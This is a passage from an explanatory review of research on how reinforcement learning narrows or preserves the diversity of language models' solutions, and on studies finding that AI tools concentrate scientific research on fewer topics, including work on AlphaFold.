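| All problems, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| All problems, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Gated, 20 passes | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping early avoided much of the loss at 256 attempts but lowered the score at one attempt by two to three points. The gated method avoided the whole loss, with a smaller drop at one attempt. On these benchmarks, it mostly preserved the base model's range and didn't extend it. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

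*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger extension, achieved with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. A teacher supplied worked solutions to about 20 of them, and the researchers then trained the model with ordinary GRPO. Across five open models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

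This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the worked solutions are a small amount of distillation. It shows that a model may need very little outside help before reinforcement learning can extend what it can solve. Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve. More passes through the same problems had the opposite effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so the length of training can't be the only factor.

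These experiments all used fairly small models, and their results don't set a limit on what larger systems can discover. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is extremely hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the proof to an unreleased internal model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those specialists had been using. This one proof is strong evidence against any claim that such systems can't find new approaches, though it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the idea or how varied the model's answers are on ordinary problems.

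### Controlling entropy

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for entropy, but the right size is hard to find. When Cui and colleagues tried this, small rewards had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate reward kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy over other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy, but reduced accuracy.

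The researchers had more success when they acted on only a few tokens. Entropy falls when a likely token gets a high advantage, and rises when a rare token does. A tiny fraction of tokens had a far stronger effect on entropy than the rest, so the researchers penalised large changes to those tokens and trained normally on the others. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 2.0 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 points for one with 32 billion. On AIME 2024, the larger model's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 36.8%.

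This is better evidence that entropy collapse holds models back than the fitted curve is, because the researchers changed the training and accuracy improved. But they measured accuracy per attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the final model could solve more problems at large k.

Developers can also change entropy by adjusting the limits that common training rules already place on how far one step can change a token's probability, known as "clipping". *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

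More entropy isn't always better. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that in training runs where the reward collapsed, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began. Holding back the tokens most likely to raise entropy made training more stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a search agent, describes problems with both too little and too much entropy. In the agent's first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. With too much entropy, an agent explores but becomes incoherent.

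### Practising every solution equally

Entropy measures variety in tokens, which may be only variety in wording. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead preserve different solutions directly. Each time the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, their method stores one example. It then trains the model on all the stored solutions equally, so a solution found once counts as much as one found a hundred times. This breaks the feedback loop that lets a solution favoured early in training become dominant.

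On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the main version of the method raised pass@8 by 90% compared with ordinary training and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. Training the model equally on each solution produced more variety than training it on solutions in proportion to how often it had found them, most clearly on three of the five tasks.

Other methods change the training signal to favour varied answers. One, GAPO, produced 2.9 times as many effective solutions on a task about choosing ingredients, but d'Aliberti and colleagues found that such gains didn't carry over reliably to other tasks.

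Extra solutions are most useful when circumstances change. The researchers took eight of a model's answers to a problem and removed an option, such as one colour or ingredient. Models trained with stored solutions were more likely to have an answer that still worked. But the method can only keep solutions the model has found, and it needs a checker that can tell them apart, which would be difficult to build for essays or business plans.

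### Searching for novelty

Storing one example of each solution resembles quality-diversity search, an older family of methods that keeps the best result for each kind of behaviour. Quality-diversity search developed partly from novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their maze experiments in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) showed that pursuing a goal directly can prevent a system from reaching it.

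A simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, controlled by a small neural network. An evolutionary program tried many networks and made altered copies of those with the best scores. In the ordinary version, a network scored more the closer the robot finished to the goal. In novelty search, the goal had no effect on the score, which was the average distance between the robot's final position and the k nearest final positions of other robots:

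novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

A robot got a low score for stopping where many others had stopped and a high score for reaching an unvisited corner. The program compared each robot with the current population and an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour had been new. A third version chose networks at random.

| Maze | Rewarded for closeness | Rewarded for novelty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
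| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the only way through first led away from it. Rewarding robots for getting close to the goal filled the population with robots stuck in those dead ends, and did no better than chance. On the medium maze, rewarding closeness and novelty search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

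The score accurately measured closeness to the goal, and a robot that reached the goal would have scored highest. The program failed because it kept improving robots that were already close and discarded those that had started on the longer route. RLVR usually gives no credit for getting close, so it instead reaches a dead end when a method that works on many problems displaces one that other problems require.

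Novelty search also failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about it. Language models have even more ways to produce useless novelty, since almost any string of random words is new. This is a good reason to count only correct answers as new solutions, as d'Aliberti and colleagues do.

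## AI tools and the narrowing of research topics

A whole scientific field could crowd into a few topics even if every AI tool worked well and every researcher chose sensibly, just as a single model can settle on one way of solving problems. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, but papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

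### Measuring the range of topics

The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a small language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI. When experts checked a sample, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. A classifier gets that score if, for example, 87.5% of the papers it flags used AI and it finds 87.5% of all the papers that did. The researchers' classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

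A second language model turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map and place papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers took 1,000 AI papers from a discipline, averaged their positions p₁ to p₁₀₀₀ to find the centre c, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

They repeated this with 1,000 random samples of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

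This measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, how evenly papers spread across topics. Shared vocabulary is a more serious problem, because papers that use AI contain terms such as "neural network", which may place them closer together on the map even when they study different things.

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". But the 4.63% is a difference in breadth between AI papers and conventional ones, and doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers make up about 0.75% of all the papers, so even if each had replaced a conventional one and breadth had fallen in proportion, the overall loss would be about 0.75% of 4.63%, or 0.03%. That loss would grow as more scientists adopt AI.

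### Benefits to individual scientists

Junior researchers who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for others. If AI use accounts for this difference, scientists have strong career reasons to adopt it.

The researchers counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, which may explain part of the difference in output. Suppose 1% of papers use AI, at random. A scientist with five papers then has a 5% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 papers has a 39% chance. AI users would look more productive even if AI had no effect. The advantage persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real benefit more plausible. But those scientists may still differ in ambition, funding or later productivity, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

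The reported 22% fall in "engagement" between scientists also comes from comparing citations. If five papers cite the same earlier work, they form ten pairs, and the measure is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. If that share were 20% for conventional work, a 22% fall would make it 15.6% for AI work.

Hao and colleagues describe the papers that cite popular AI research as "lonely crowds" and argue that they often duplicate one another. But an AI paper may also attract citations from many fields because it offers a useful tool, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same tool have little reason to cite each other. Two of the team's results fit this explanation. Papers citing an AI paper spanned a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a conventional paper, and pairs that did not cite each other were usually on less related topics than pairs that did.

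The evidence for duplication is that the closest pairs without a citation between them were much closer together than the closest pairs with one. However, the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of those would probably be closer together even without duplication.

### Why data-rich topics attract too many people

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research towards topics with plenty of data, where the tools work best. They found that AI use was more common in such topics and almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority.

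This would be a form of inherited bias, because the amount of data on a topic reflects what earlier scientists chose to measure. It could also lead to over-commitment. Suppose 100 scientists choose between a data-rich topic and a neglected one. The data-rich topic offers 20 findings a year, shared equally among the people working on it. Each person on the neglected topic makes 0.4 findings a year. Scientists will move to the data-rich topic until it also offers 0.4 findings each, which happens when 50 people work there. An AI tool then raises the number of findings the data-rich topic offers each year to 30.

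| | Scientists on the data-rich topic | Findings there | Findings on the neglected topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| With the tool, everyone choosing freely | 75 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| With the tool, best division | 30 | 30 | 28 | 58 |

(The last row assumes that nobody can make more than one finding a year.)

The tool makes the data-rich topic more productive, but another 25 scientists move there and the total number of findings doesn't change. Most of the newcomers make findings that others would have made anyway, although each could have added 0.4 findings elsewhere. No scientist can do better by moving alone, so nobody has a reason to correct the imbalance. James Evans, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, told the public radio station WYSO (2026) that if everyone relied on AI to choose research directions, it would be "a kind of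 a public goods problem".

The example is deliberately extreme because it assumes that duplicated work adds nothing. In real science, repeating a result helps establish whether it is true. Hao and colleagues also accept that a narrower focus may speed up practical solutions to important problems.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that existing data can misdirect a search. In a laboratory experiment, showing participants the value of one attractive project lowered their earnings and led to fewer breakthroughs, because they relied more on others to explore. The paper also found that, in the search for genes involved in disease, diseases with promising early results were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than those where early efforts had failed. Competition between researchers reduced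 the effect but did not remove it.

Kim (2023) found a similar trade-off in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, with an earlier technology that used known protein structures as templates for working out new ones. It sped up research, but scientists concentrated on less important problems.

### Later studies of AI papers

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found that AI papers are concentrated in fewer topics, using a different classifier on 227 million works in 46 fields. In most fields, the five most common topics accounted for a share of AI-based works about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. This gap is not directly comparable to the 4.63% figure, which measures something different. Both studies used the OpenAlex database, so they are not fully independent.

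Castro-Torres and colleagues think the concentration arises because scientists have so far used AI in the few topics where it fits. They think it also has unused potential in other topics. If so, AI research may broaden as the tools improve, and AI may not have drawn anyone away from other topics. Comparing AI papers with other papers can't distinguish this explanation from the one Hao and colleagues prefer.

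AI papers can also be more original individually while covering a narrower range of topics as a group. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared over a million papers on measures of creativity that combine novelty with citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools scored highest for combining known ideas in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new concepts. But a hundred papers could each combine ideas in an unusual way and still all concern the same disease. Since AI papers attract more citations, they may also score higher on these measures for reasons other than originality.

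### What AlphaFold changed

Stronger evidence comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure. In 2021 scientists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, many of which nobody had solved by experiment, which let researchers compare work on different proteins before and after the release.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the range of research topics widened after AlphaFold2. Before it, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in their data had an experimental structure. Afterwards, basic research on the other 92% rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the proteins that already had one. Early drug development did not shift in the same way.

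Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found a narrowing in laboratory experiments. They compared proteins by how much of each structure AlphaFold2 could predict with confidence. For proteins it could predict in full, the number of experimental structures added to the public archive rose by 41%, and additions for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and most of the newly solved proteins were close relatives of solved ones. Structures showing how proteins change shape or bind to other molecules became more common, while new protein families and new folds became rarer.

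These results are compatible. A predicted structure helps biologists study a neglected protein, but it also gives laboratories less reason to spend $100,000 or more on solving that protein's structure for the first time. Research that uses structures can therefore spread across more proteins while the experiments that determine structures become more concentrated. Hill and Stein's finding of almost no change in the overall rate of experiments is also consistent with the 41% rise, because Mohnen and Gans measured that rise relative to proteins with poorer predictions.

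A third study, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), is harder to reconcile with the narrowing. Sun and colleagues tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. The change was concentrated among proteins with confident predictions, but Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures for those proteins. Sun and colleagues followed the field over time instead of comparing individual proteins by coverage, which may explain part of the disagreement.

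The experiments also affect later AI systems, because developers train those systems on the archive. Mohnen and Gans warn that the archive could grow quickly while adding little information about unfamiliar proteins. This would be a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, although here scientists decide what to study and the software only makes some choices more attractive.

### Newer models and untested hypotheses

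The *Nature* study's data end in March 2025, and most of them predate today's models. The most common methods it counted as AI include principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older than AI. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers from 2023 onwards but call that analysis preliminary.

More capable AI might widen the range of research topics instead. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which limited AI makes familiar research easier, so scientists do more of it, and only sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore. The models don't establish how capable the AI must be.

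Scientists also use chatbots to choose topics, which could narrow research in another way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, these users often asked it to suggest what to investigate. If a model gives thousands of scientists similar suggestions, research across a whole field could become less varied. The study did not measure how similar the suggestions were. Scientists also usually supplied the idea themselves when developing specific questions.

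In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers. Computational work had become faster, but physical experiments and checking had not kept up. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month gains little from having 20 instead of 12, except a wider choice of which to test.

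With a wider choice of experiments, scientists could do more adventurous research or pick the experiments most likely to succeed. The survey gives some support to both possibilities, as respondents reported "a tilt toward safer questions" but also more insights from other fields. These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey did not measure the range of topics they studied.

### Gathering new kinds of data

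Hao and colleagues propose building AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data from areas they could not previously study, instead of only analysing existing data. This addresses the cause they suspect, and the survey suggests that experiments are now a bottleneck. However, they did not test the proposal, and no published trial appears to have measured whether such tools widen the range of topics across a field.

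The AlphaFold studies provide indirect evidence. Hill and Stein's results suggest that scientists will study neglected proteins once they have information about them, but that information came from predictions, not new measurements. Mohnen and Gans describe an incentive problem. The first structure from an unfamiliar family may be valuable for training later AI systems, but the laboratory that pays for it may not benefit from that use.

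Public funding can make up for this, but it is expensive. From 2000 to 2017, the American Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from large families with no solved structures. Fewer than 3% of its targets led to a structure in the public archive, and each success cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Automated laboratories might make such work cheaper, but they would also make experiments on popular proteins cheaper.
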